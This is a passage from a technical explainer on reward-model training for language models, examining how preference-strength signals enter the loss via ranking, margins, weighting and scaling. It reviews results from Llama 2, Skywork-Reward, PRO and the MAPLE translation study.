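| 0.5 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.93 |

When two preferences both have a reward gap of 1, Bradley-Terry training pushes each gap up by 0.27. ResponseRank pushes the stronger preference's gap up by 0.58 and the weaker one's down by 0.15.

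When a group has only one comparison, its probability is e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1) = σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore include comparisons without a strength signal by putting each in its own group.

Comparisons of equal strength have to go into separate rankings. Longer rankings contain more information but are more sensitive to errors. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the strength values in one experiment, full-length rankings performed worse than plain Bradley-Terry, while rankings of two comparisons were much more robust.

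### Checking the distances in simulation

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of score gaps, so Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). They draw random pairs of items a and b, and correlate the absolute gaps between their true scores u with the absolute gaps between the predicted scores û:

PDC = corr(|u(a) − u(b)|, |û(a) − û(b)|)

A PDC of 1 means that the predicted gaps are a perfect increasing linear function of the true ones, and a PDC of 0 means that they are uncorrelated. Changing the unit or zero point of the scores does not change the PDC. A model that reverses every preference can also get a PDC of 1, because taking absolute values removes the direction of each preference, so PDC has to be used alongside pairwise accuracy.

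A model that has learned only the order can still have a positive PDC. If three items have true scores of 0, 1 and 10 and a model predicts 0, 1 and 2, the PDC is 0.59. The first and last items are the furthest apart in both sets of scores, which produces the positive correlation.

Calculating the PDC requires the true scores, which are available in simulations. Here a random neural network supplied them, and each reward model learned from up to 50 comparisons. The simulated response times depended on the true gaps, with a different speed for each of five groups. With all the data, the averages over 100 runs were:

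| How choices and times arose | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61 to 83% of the data. When the comparisons were not divided into groups, its PDC fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below that of plain Bradley-Terry in all three settings.

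### Agreement, grades and time on real data

Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three strength signals on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 human comparisons. Four annotators judged each pair, marking their preference as clear or slight. For training, the team took the direction of each preference from one randomly chosen annotator and varied only the strength signal. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, a public test of how often a reward model gives the better response a higher score:

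| Strength signal | Groups | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | None | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | None | 55.6 |
| One annotator's stated strength | By annotator | 53.2 |
| Response time | By annotator and text length | 47.2 |
| Random order | None | 47.7 |

Agreement improved the score by 3.0 points. The 0.6-point gain from stated strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and response time did no better than a random order. The recorded times covered the whole annotation task, including grades for several qualities and written justifications. They correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, even within a single annotator's work. Response time might do better in a dataset that timed only the choice.

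The agreement score includes the grades, so its advantage over stated strength does not mean that grades are useless. The score is the average of all four annotators' grades, where a clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with the opposite sign if it favors the other response. Three clear votes for A and one slight vote for B give (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The experiment compared four people's grades with one person's, and averaging four independent judgments halves the random error.

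Agreement also has more levels than stated strength, which has only two. Most rankings by stated strength therefore contained two comparisons, and a third of the comparisons were not ranked with any other. Rankings by agreement contained 4.6 comparisons on average. The longer rankings explain only part of agreement's advantage, since agreement still beat Bradley-Terry when the team limited the rankings to two comparisons.

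Another explanation is that agreement identifies unreliable labels. When annotators are divided, the choice used as the training label is more likely to be the minority one. ResponseRank puts such comparisons near the bottom of a ranking, so training pushes less toward a large gap between the two responses' scores. The extra votes did not help when the four judgments were averaged into a target probability for a Bradley-Terry loss. The RewardBench 2 score was then 0.4 points lower than with single labels, a difference well within chance.

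ResponseRank, using annotator agreement to measure preference strength, matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair needed four annotators instead of one, so it took 2.8 times as many judgments in total.

RewardBench 2 also measures only whether the model ranks responses correctly, so the gain doesn't show that the gaps became more accurate. A small test on four simulated control tasks measured the effect on policies, using exact reward differences as the strength signal. The final policies had higher average rewards with ResponseRank in three of the tasks, but each setting had only five runs and most of the differences were within statistical error.

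## Adding a margin to the reward model's loss

The simplest way to use a preference distance in training is to subtract it from the score gap. Each pair gets a margin m, and its loss becomes

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

With m = 0 this is the ordinary log loss. With m = 1, a pair with a score gap of 1 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, the same as a tied pair without a margin. In effect, the margin moves the whole loss curve to the right by m. The size of the slope, which determines how hard a pair pulls on the gap, becomes σ(m − Δ):

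| Score gap Δ | Pull, no margin | Pull, m = 1 | Pull, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With a margin of 3, a pair with a reward gap of 3 gives a loss gradient of magnitude 0.50 with respect to the gap, the same as a tied pair gives without a margin. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap beyond m, though more slowly, rather than stopping there.

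A margin changes the pull much less for pairs in the wrong order, because the pull can't exceed 1 and is already close to 1 for badly misordered pairs. At a gap of −3, a margin of 3 raises the pull only from 0.95 to just under 1, while at a gap of 5 it makes the pull 18 times as large. For large gaps the log loss is close to e^(−Δ), so subtracting m from the gap multiplies the loss by about e^m, which is 20 for m = 3. A margin therefore works much like an extra weight on the pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

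A graded margin adds information about preference strength, which a fixed margin does not because it is the same for every pair. Suppose m is 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", and the model currently gives one pair of each kind a reward gap of 2. Training widens both gaps, but the loss gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.73 for the "much better" pair and 0.27 for the "slightly better" pair.

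### What a margin does to the scores

Once m is above zero, σ(Δ − m) is no longer the probability that one response beats the other. Say A scores 1 higher than B, and the margin is 3 whichever of them a person prefers. The formula gives σ(1 − 3) = 0.12 for a preference for A and σ(−1 − 3) = 0.02 for a preference for B. These add up to 0.14, so the loss is not a Bradley-Terry likelihood, and minimizing it does not give Bradley-Terry scores. (One can assign the missing 0.86 to ties and weaker preferences, which turns the margin into a threshold between grades.)

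The difference shows up when people disagree. If many people judge the same pair, and every judgment has the same margin, the loss is lowest at these gaps:

| Share preferring A | Gap, no margin | Gap, m = 1 | Gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With a margin of 3, a 60% majority produces the gap that a 91% majority would produce without the margin. The margin also stretches the gaps unevenly, making the gap for a 60% majority almost six times as large and the gap for a 90% majority a little over twice as large, so changing β in the policy's objective can't undo the stretching. For a 75% majority at β = 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds between the two responses by 40 instead of 3.

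Graded margins don't give a strong minority much more influence either. Suppose 70% of people find A slightly better (m = 1) and 30% find B much better (m = 3). The average grade favors B, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. But the loss is lowest when A scores 1.3 higher than B, compared with 0.85 higher without margins. At a gap of 0.85, the margins increase the size of the gradient from each judgment for B by 40%, from 0.70 to 0.98, which is close to its maximum of 1. They increase it for each judgment for A by about 80%, from 0.30 to 0.54. A developer who wants scores to follow average preference strength needs a different loss.

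### The Llama 2 experiment

The *Llama 2* team added graded margins to its reward models so that clearly different responses would get clearly different scores. Annotators had chosen among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The team tried two sets of margins for its helpfulness model. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Pairwise accuracy on held-out data was:

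| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Average accuracy rose by half a point at most. The largest gain was 1.6 points, on the strongest preferences, where the small margins had already given a gain of 1.3 points. Tripling the margins raised accuracy slightly more on the three stronger grades but lowered it by 0.7 points on the near-ties. Near-ties had a margin of zero in every version, so this drop must have come through the shared parameters, as training put more weight on the other pairs.

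The team argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model, and by that standard the large margins were a reasonable choice. The evidence is thin, though, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The team held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 weekly batches, and even with 14,000 test pairs, a single accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are more reliable than that because all three were tested on the same pairs, but a second training run could still have changed their order.

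A more basic problem is that the experiment didn't test whether the grades themselves helped or whether any margin would have done as well. A version with a fixed margin, or one with the grades shuffled among the pairs, would have tested this. Both sets of margins also had equal steps between grades, so they differed only in overall size.

The margins affected the scores more than accuracy. Scores on the test set split into a high and a low cluster, and the split was sharper with the large margins. This is roughly what one would expect if a margin turns modest majorities into wide score gaps. The team warned that reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes and suggested work on calibrating the scores. Still, when three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7, answers with higher ratings had higher average scores from the team's reward models.

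### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

A year later, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that a margin helps most when data are scarce. With enough pairs, a reward model can learn from the choices alone which differences people respond to consistently.

Another explanation is that Meta was already using the grades as a filter. It kept only pairs from the top two grades, which would have had margins of 3 and 2 under the large margins from *Llama 2*. That is not far from a fixed margin. The filter had already removed the near-ties and "slightly better" pairs, whose margins would have differed most from the rest.

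Over the 14 batches of preference data for *Llama 2*, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" pairs fell, because better models produced responses that were harder to tell apart. With such data, fewer pairs get a large margin.

Margins have not become standard since then, as most developers still reduce grades to a plain choice, according to Lambert's late-2026 account. Developers who do train on grades can also multiply the loss by the grade, which worked better than subtracting a margin in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

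### Fixed margins in Skywork-Reward

Another negative result comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 pairs from public datasets, using eight different losses, and tested each version on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2:

| Loss | How it works | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 93.8 |
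| Bradley-Terry with temperature | −log σ(Δ/T), with a constant T | 93.7 |
| Focal | Extra weight on pairs with small or negative gaps | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Focal weighting that also discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Bradley-Terry with a differently curved logarithm | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Classifies each response separately as preferred or rejected | 87.6 |

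None of these losses uses a graded label. The hinge and squared-error losses contain a margin, but it is the same for every pair, and the additive loss −log σ(Δ − m) is not among the eight. The results are therefore evidence against two kinds of fixed margin, but they provide little evidence about graded ones.

With a fixed margin, the squared-error loss penalizes gaps that are too large as well as too small, so it pushes every pair toward the same gap, whether the rejected response contains a typo or a dangerous dose. Whitfill and Slocum used the same formula with a separate target for each pair, which avoids this problem. The hinge loss is less rigid, since a pair contributes no gradient once its gap reaches m. Compared with Bradley-Terry, the hinge loss scored lower on ordinary chat (94.1 against 95.8) and slightly higher on safety (92.6 against 92.0).

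Graded margins would have been possible. For almost three quarters of the pairs, a reward model had scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected responses, so a score difference was available. Another 7,221 pairs came from HelpSteer2, where people had rated both responses.

The cross-entropy loss is essentially the classifier that Sun and colleagues found better than Bradley-Terry for picking the best of 500 responses. Here it performed by far the worst, so that advantage does not hold in every setting.

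Most of the other differences are too small to show which loss is better. Liu and colleagues report one score per loss without error bars, and Bradley-Terry leads the hinge loss by half a point. Changing the data affected the score at least as much. The training set contained thousands of prompts that overlapped with the test set, and removing most of them and retraining raised the score by 0.5 points. Training on a more carefully filtered set of 66,000 pairs raised it to 96.3, although the team could not rule out overfitting to the benchmark.

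### Margins inferred by reward models

Many datasets have no grades. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) inferred margins for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from the choices alone. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and used the average of the ten score gaps as each pair's margin.

In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The preferred response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address, and the average gap was 9.16. In another pair, both responses ask the user almost the same question about a running program, and the average gap was 0.003. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models tended to favor the response the annotator had rejected.

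To check these values, the team asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gaps, on 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. The average gap predicts well which labels another judge would accept. But it may not measure preference strength, since the typo pair would also get a large average.

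Negative margins suggest that much of the benefit may come from handling wrong labels. Suppose the average gap for a pair is −5.86, and the new model also scores the labeled winner 5.86 below the other response. Without a margin, the pair pulls at almost full strength to reverse the order. With a margin of −5.86, the pull is 0.50. The margin makes training more tolerant of a label that the ten models found implausible. (The paper's printed formula places the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.)

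Wang and colleagues report that the margin improved the reward model when they applied it to all the data, and conclude that it almost always helps. They present the comparison as training curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly, because the gaps there were already large. It worked better when combined with label smoothing, which trains the model toward a probability slightly below 1 for the recorded choice.

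Other results were less favorable. With or without the margin, accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell. On validation data that GPT-4 had relabeled or confirmed, the accuracy of both versions fluctuated considerably, while versions that also corrected or softened the suspicious labels were much steadier. The team saw the same pattern when it trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. With the plain reward model or the one with only a margin, the policy moved away from its starting point rapidly and erratically late in training, but with the three reward models that dealt with wrong labels, it moved away steadily.

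The ten models learned from the same labels as the final one, so their average gap contains no new human judgments. Training on that gap transfers the ten models' combined predictions to a single model. Averaging several models often improves predictions by itself, so any improvement may come from the averaging rather than the margin. A fairer baseline would have been the average score of the ten models, or a single model trained to match that average without a margin.

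### Does correct ranking require a margin?

The experiments leave it unclear whether margins help much in practice, but Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Mind the Gap* that the usual losses do not guarantee correct ranking without a margin.

Their starting point is that training minimizes the log loss, while a developer wants few pairs in the wrong order. A guarantee would say that if a model's loss is close to the best that any model of its kind can achieve, its ranking error is close to the best too. The proof constructs a case where this fails:

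1. Take two responses that are so similar that every model of the given kind scores them within 0.01 of each other. Suppose everyone prefers the second.
2. The best model gives the second response a lead of nearly 0.01, for a loss of about 0.688.
3. A model that scores every response 0 has a loss of 0.693 on this pair, only 0.005 above the best.
4. By the paper's convention for ties, this model picks the first response, so its ranking error is 100% while the best model's is 0%.

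Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers brings the two losses arbitrarily close together, but the ranking errors stay just as far apart. The argument applies to any continuous loss that never rises as the gap grows, as long as the class of models contains at least one such pair for each small number. Neural networks plausibly meet this condition, since their scores change smoothly with their inputs.

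In this example the loss is near the best achievable value, which is far above zero. A log loss near zero would rule out a high ranking error, because every misordered or tied pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.07, for example, means that at most about 10% of pairs are in the wrong order. The stronger claim in Mohri and Zhong's abstract, that minimizing the loss to zero "can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high", is therefore false for the log loss. For the ordinary DPO loss, they themselves prove that driving the loss to zero produces a perfect ranking if the data contain finitely many pairs and no contradictory labels, and the model can order all the pairs correctly and scale up its scores without limit.

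Human preferences are far from this ideal, so the concern remains. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If people split 63 to 37 on every pair, the average loss can't fall below 0.66. By the same arithmetic, a reward model with that loss could put up to 95% of pairs in the wrong order.

### How far a margin repairs the guarantee

A hard margin solves the problem. Suppose every model must score the two responses in each pair at least m apart. If 80% of people prefer A to B, ranking B higher raises the expected error from 20% to 80%, an increase of 0.6. It also raises the expected loss by at least 0.6 × m. A model whose loss is within 0.05 of the best therefore has a ranking error within 0.05/m of the best, apart from correction terms for how well one model can fit all pairs at once.

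Continuous models can't obey such a rule in general. If a model prefers the longer answer for one prompt and the shorter answer for another, and the first prompt could change gradually into the second, the gap has to pass through zero on the way. Mohri and Zhong therefore turn to the softer version, −log σ(Δ − m), which penalizes small gaps without forbidding them. A misordered pair now has a loss of at least log(1 + e^m), so

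ranking error ≤ average loss / log(1 + e^m)

From this they derive a bound on how far the ranking error can exceed the best achievable ranking error. The bound has the form they wanted, plus an extra term due to the margin. This term is the best achievable loss divided by log(1 + e^m), minus the best achievable ranking error.

That extra term cancels much of the improvement. In the example with two nearly identical responses, no model can create a gap larger than 0.01. With m = 3, the best achievable loss is 3.039 and log(1 + e^3) is 3.049. The extra term is their ratio, 0.997, so the bound allows a ranking error of almost 100%, just as before. When people split 63 to 37, a margin of 3 lowers the worst case only from 95% to 87%. The same proof works with m = 0, so the ordinary loss has a guarantee of the same form. The theory gives a reason to expect that margins can help, but it does not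 show that the additive loss needs one.

The extra term becomes small when a model can rank every pair correctly and make its gaps much larger than the margin. For models with limited gaps, Mohri and Zhong recommend losses that rise more steeply on misordered pairs. If no gap can exceed 2 and the margin is 3, the extra term is at least 0.43 for the log loss but could be as low as 0.125 for a cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 + m − Δ)³. In a test on Anthropic's preference data with a margin of 1, the cubic loss reached an accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 71.6% for the log loss. People agree on such comparisons far less than 99.7% of the time, so a model that matches nearly every label has probably also learned the labeling errors. A steep loss makes this more likely because it gives the most influence to badly misordered pairs, which are often mislabeled.

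For models whose scores have no practical limit, the paper recommends making the margin as large as stable training permits. The *Llama 2* results don't support this, since tripling the margins slightly lowered average accuracy.

The theory also barely covers graded labels. Mohri and Zhong argue against using one large margin for every pair, because it would force a model to learn artificial differences between near-synonyms. They extend their bound to margins m that vary from pair to pair, dividing each pair's loss by log(1 + e^m). But the bound holds for any positive margins, whether they come from human grades or are chosen at random.

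Their own method, which they test with DPO, uses margins proportional to the distance between the two texts, for example in wording or meaning. They suggest the score gap from a stronger reward model as an alternative, which would be closer to a preference distance. The distance between texts can be a poor substitute for a preference distance. Recommending 50 mg of a medicine instead of 5 mg adds a single character, so a margin based on edit distance would be close to zero for a potentially fatal error. Two equally good poems on the same subject might share hardly any words and get one of the largest margins in the dataset.

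## Scaling or weighting the loss by preference distance

A margin subtracts the preference distance from the score gap. A developer can also multiply by the distance, either inside the sigmoid or outside it. Multiplying the score gap by a distance d gives the scaled loss

loss = −log σ(dΔ)

and multiplying the whole loss by a number m gives the weighted loss

loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Both are the ordinary log loss when the multiplier is 1. They look alike on paper but train a model quite differently. The pull on the gap (the size of the loss's slope) is d × σ(−dΔ) for the scaled loss and m × σ(−Δ) for the weighted loss. For a pair graded "much better", with a margin, weight or scale of 3, the pulls are:

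| Score gap Δ | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Scale of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

A weight of 3 triples the gradient at every score gap. At a gap of 1, this has almost the same effect as the margin. At other gaps, the margin mostly affects pairs the model already ranks correctly, while the weight adds the most to the gradient for pairs it ranks incorrectly.

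With d = 3, the scaled loss treats a gap of 1 as if it were 3. Its gradient is larger than that of the plain loss for a misordered pair, but smaller once the gap passes log 2, or about 0.69. At a gap of 1, the gradient is only about half that of the plain loss. The plain loss falls to 0.05 at a gap of 3, and the scaled loss falls to the same value at a gap of 1. Scaling therefore reduces the gap needed to reach a low loss when the preference is strong.

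### The gaps each loss produces

Suppose many people judge the same pair, and every judgment has a distance of 3. Each loss is lowest at a different gap:

| Share preferring A | Plain | Weight of 3 | Scale of 3 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 5.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 1.53 | 7.58 |

In the earlier example of the typo and the dangerous dose, 99% of people pick the better answer in both cases, but they grade the typo 1 and the dose 3. Weighting the loss gives both pairs a reward gap of 4.6, the same as without grades. Scaling gives the typo a gap of 4.6 and the dose a gap of 1.5, so the reward model would penalize the typo more than the dose. At β = 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds in favor of the better answer by 99 for the typo and by only 4.6 for the dose.

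Weights do change the result when people grade the same pair differently. In an earlier example, 70% of people found A slightly better and 30% found B much better, and margins of 1 and 3 still left A ahead by 1.3. Weights of 1 and 3 put B ahead, because the best gap is the logarithm of A's total weight divided by B's:

Δ = log((0.7 × 1)/(0.3 × 3)) = −0.25

Scaling also favors B, by 0.12.

Weights also matter when pairs share parameters, so that fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse. Suppose a model can widen the gap for a "much better" pair only by narrowing the gap for a "slightly better" pair by the same amount. The plain loss leaves both gaps at zero. Weights of 3 and 1 give the stronger preference a gap of 1.10 and the weaker one a gap of −1.10. Margins of 3 and 1 give 1.00 and −1.00, and scales of 3 and 1 give 0.45 and −0.45. All three methods therefore favor the stronger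 preference in this kind of conflict, which is the kind Whitfill and Slocum used in their proof. So a method can produce the wrong gaps for isolated pairs and still make better trade-offs between conflicting pairs.

### A larger distance as less noise

The scaled loss entered language-model training with *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PRO, a method that trains a language model directly on ranked lists using the Plackett-Luce formula. PRO scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and adds a fine-tuning loss that trains the model to imitate the top response. Song and colleagues worried that the plain formula penalizes every lower-ranked response in the same way, even one that is almost as good as the response above it. They therefore divided each score by a temperature equal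 to 1 over the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, which is the same as multiplying the score by that gap.

Zhu, Trenous and colleagues (2024), in *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*, adapted this method to translation, took the distances from human ratings, and gave a justification for pairs. Gumbel noise that is γ times as large as standard gives a choice probability of σ(Δ/γ), and setting γ to 1/d turns this into σ(dΔ). Their score for a translation is log π(y | x), with no reference model, so the formula becomes

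P(y_1 beats y_2) = π(y_1 | x)^d / (π(y_1 | x)^d + π(y_2 | x)^d)

If the model is twice as likely to write y_1 as y_2, the probability that y_1 is preferred to y_2 is 2/3 when d = 1 and 8/9 when d = 3.

People plausibly judge clear differences more consistently, and Khorasani and colleagues found some evidence of this in graded labels. Bradley-Terry already models this consistency as a larger score gap, whereas the scaled formula models it as lower noise, so a smaller gap is enough.

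### Is this a coherent model of the label?

The scaled formula at least defines valid probabilities, because for a given d, the probabilities of the two possible preferences add up to 1. This is not true with a margin. If a developer knew in advance how noisy each comparison would be, σ(dΔ) would be a good model of the choice.

Zhu and colleagues did not have such advance knowledge, because they took both the distance and the order from the same ratings. If a translator rates one translation 5.6 and another 5.0, the winner and the distance of 0.6 come from the same judgment, so the distance cannot be a cause of the noise in that judgment. The model should instead describe the signed difference z, which is 0.6 here but could have been −0.6 or 3.

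The generalized Bradley-Terry model takes this approach. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) developed its theory with Tournesol in mind, a platform whose users compare online videos. In the form given by *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), the probability of a signed difference z is

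P(z) ∝ f(z) × e^(zΔ)

where f(z) describes how often each difference occurs when the two items have equal scores. If z can only be −1 or 1, and f treats both alike, this is Bradley-Terry in different units.

The scaled loss turns out to be one part of this model. Suppose f is symmetric, and we know that the size of z is d but not its sign. Then f cancels, and the probability that the sign is positive is

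e^(dΔ)/(e^(dΔ) + e^(−dΔ)) = σ(2dΔ)

This is the scaled formula, apart from a factor of 2 that a change of units removes. The scaled formula therefore has a coherent interpretation as the probability of the direction given the distance. It leaves out the probability of the distance itself, which contains the information that large distances are more common when the score gap is large.

With that part included, the pull on the gap becomes the observed z minus the model's average z at the current gap. Suppose grades run from −3 to 3 without 0, and all are equally common between equal responses. At a score gap of 1, the model's average grade is 2.5. A pair graded 3 then pulls the gap up by 0.5, and a pair graded 1 pulls it down by 1.5. The scaled loss never pulls a gap down just because a preference was weak.

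### Three translations worked through

For lists, Zhu and colleagues put the distances into the Plackett-Luce formula. Writing s_j for the log-likelihood log π(y_j | x), the loss is

loss = −∑ log [ e^(d_ii s_i) / ∑ e^(d_ij s_j) ]

The outer sum runs over the successive choices i, and the inner sum runs over every translation still available at that choice. For a lower-ranked translation j, d_ij is the rating of i minus the rating of j. The chosen translation's distance from itself is zero, so its multiplier d_ii is set to the largest of the other distances.

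Suppose three translations are rated 5.6, 5.0 and 2.0, and each has a log-likelihood of −10. At the first choice, the multipliers are 3.6, 0.6 and 3.6, so the exponents are −36, −6 and −36. Since e^(−6) is much larger than e^(−36), the formula gives nearly all the probability to the second translation. The first translation, which is the best, gets a probability of about one in 10 trillion, so the loss is 30. At the second choice, both remaining translations have a multiplier of 3.0, so each has a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69.

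The loss pushes on the log-likelihoods as follows, with plain Plackett-Luce for comparison:

| Rating | First choice | Second choice | Total | Total, plain Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | +3.6 | none | +3.6 | +0.67 |
| 5.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.83 |

Training pushes the close second down a little at the first choice and up more at the second, so overall it becomes more likely. Zhu and colleagues wanted this, because suppressing a translation that differs from the best only in word order could damage the model. But plain Plackett-Luce also pushes the close second up in this example, and with either loss that push is a quarter as strong as the push on the best translation.

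More importantly, the pushes with distances add up to +3.0, whereas the plain pushes add up to zero because plain Plackett-Luce depends only on score differences. With unequal multipliers, adding 1 to each log-likelihood raises the first exponent by 3.6 and the second by only 0.6, which lowers the loss. The winner of each choice always has the largest multiplier, so a shared increase can never raise the loss. Adding distances therefore also pushes the model to make the listed translations more likely overall, much as ordinary fine-tuning does.

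In this example the effect is very strong. A push of 3.6 on the best translation is what fine-tuning on it with a weight of 3.6 would produce. Nor does the push fade quickly. If the second translation stays at −10, the formula favors the best one over it only when the best one's log-likelihood exceeds −1.7, which means a 19% chance of writing that exact sentence. (A list of two has no such effect, because both translations get the same multiplier.)

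Unequal multipliers also break Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is removed. At the first choice, the odds of the second translation against the third are about 10 trillion to 1, but they become even once the best translation is removed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest imagining that a different judge, with their own preferences, makes each successive choice. That makes the formula mathematically possible, but it seems unlikely to describe how a translator ranks a list.

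### The MAPLE experiment

To test the method, the team built MAPLE, a dataset of translations between English and German and between English and Chinese. Its training set has 1,100 source sentences for each of the four directions, with five translations per sentence. One is a reference translation from a public test set, and the other four come from VicunaMT, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on 30,000 sentence pairs. The team favored source sentences that were difficult for this model, because easy ones would have produced mostly high ratings.

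Two professional translators saw all five translations together and rated each from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.2, and the team averaged their ratings. The scale had written definitions. For example, a 3 meant the main meaning was lost, and a 5 meant the meaning was fully preserved but the wording did not sound native. In 21% of cases, VicunaMT's main translation was rated higher than the reference, so imitating references would sometimes teach the model a worse translation.

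The table shows results for VicunaMT and for a second model based on Mistral. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality, here averaged over the four directions on a 2022 test set:

| Training on MAPLE | VicunaMT | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 81.03 |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.07 | 81.79 |
| Ranking and fine-tuning loss, no distances | 82.22 | 81.92 |
| Ranking with distances and fine-tuning loss | 83.00 | 82.56 |
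| Ranking with distances, no fine-tuning loss | 83.00 | 82.54 |
| Ranking only | 74.65 | 60.70 |

With distances, the method beat fine-tuning by 0.93 points for VicunaMT and 0.77 for Mistral. Without them, the advantage was only about 0.15. Human translators rated VicunaMT trained with distances 2.5 to 5.0% higher than VicunaMT fine-tuned on references, depending on the translation direction. Fine-tuning on up to 1.4 million sentence pairs never matched training with the method on 4,400 rated examples. But the human ratings and the larger fine-tuning runs tested the whole method, so only the comparison in the table isolates the effect of the distances.

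That comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the team removed the distances by setting every multiplier to 1, which also changed the multipliers' average size. Multiplying every score gap by 2, for example, would add no information about any translation, but it would change how soon each comparison stopped influencing the model and how much the ranking loss counted relative to the fine-tuning loss. A control run with every multiplier set to the average distance would have separated the effect of the ratings from the effect of the multipliers' average size.

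Setting the multipliers to 1 also removed the built-in push toward higher likelihoods. This could explain why dropping the fine-tuning loss made no difference with distances but made the results much worse without them. With neither the distances nor that loss, nothing stopped the model from lowering the likelihood of all five translations as long as the order improved. The team found that the version without distances needed a larger fine-tuning weight, which made it behave more like fine-tuning alone. A second control could have shuffled the ratings between lists and sorted each list by its new ratings. This would have kept the multipliers unequal but made them meaningless, and it would also have destroyed the original order. Shuffling only the sizes of the steps between ranks would be the better test because it would keep that order.

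In the experiment, this loss worked better than plain Plackett-Luce on the same translations, but it is unclear how much of the 0.78-point difference for VicunaMT came from using the distances.

Wide differences in quality also seem to have been useful. When the team trained on fewer than five translations per sentence, keeping the best one and the worst ones gave better results than keeping only the best ones. The advantage was larger when they kept fewer translations, especially two. This result may be more relevant to choosing which translations to compare than to putting their distance into the loss.

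### The same pattern in PRO

Song and colleagues had run a similar test on dialogue, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained on the original pairs and on lists of three, in which another language model supplied the extra response. A reward model that had played no part in training then scored the results out of 100:

| Training data | Full PRO | No distances | No fine-tuning loss | Neither |
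|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 55.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 46.2 |
| Lists with a response from Alpaca | 58.7 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 32.3 |
| Lists with a response from ChatGPT | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 43.2 |

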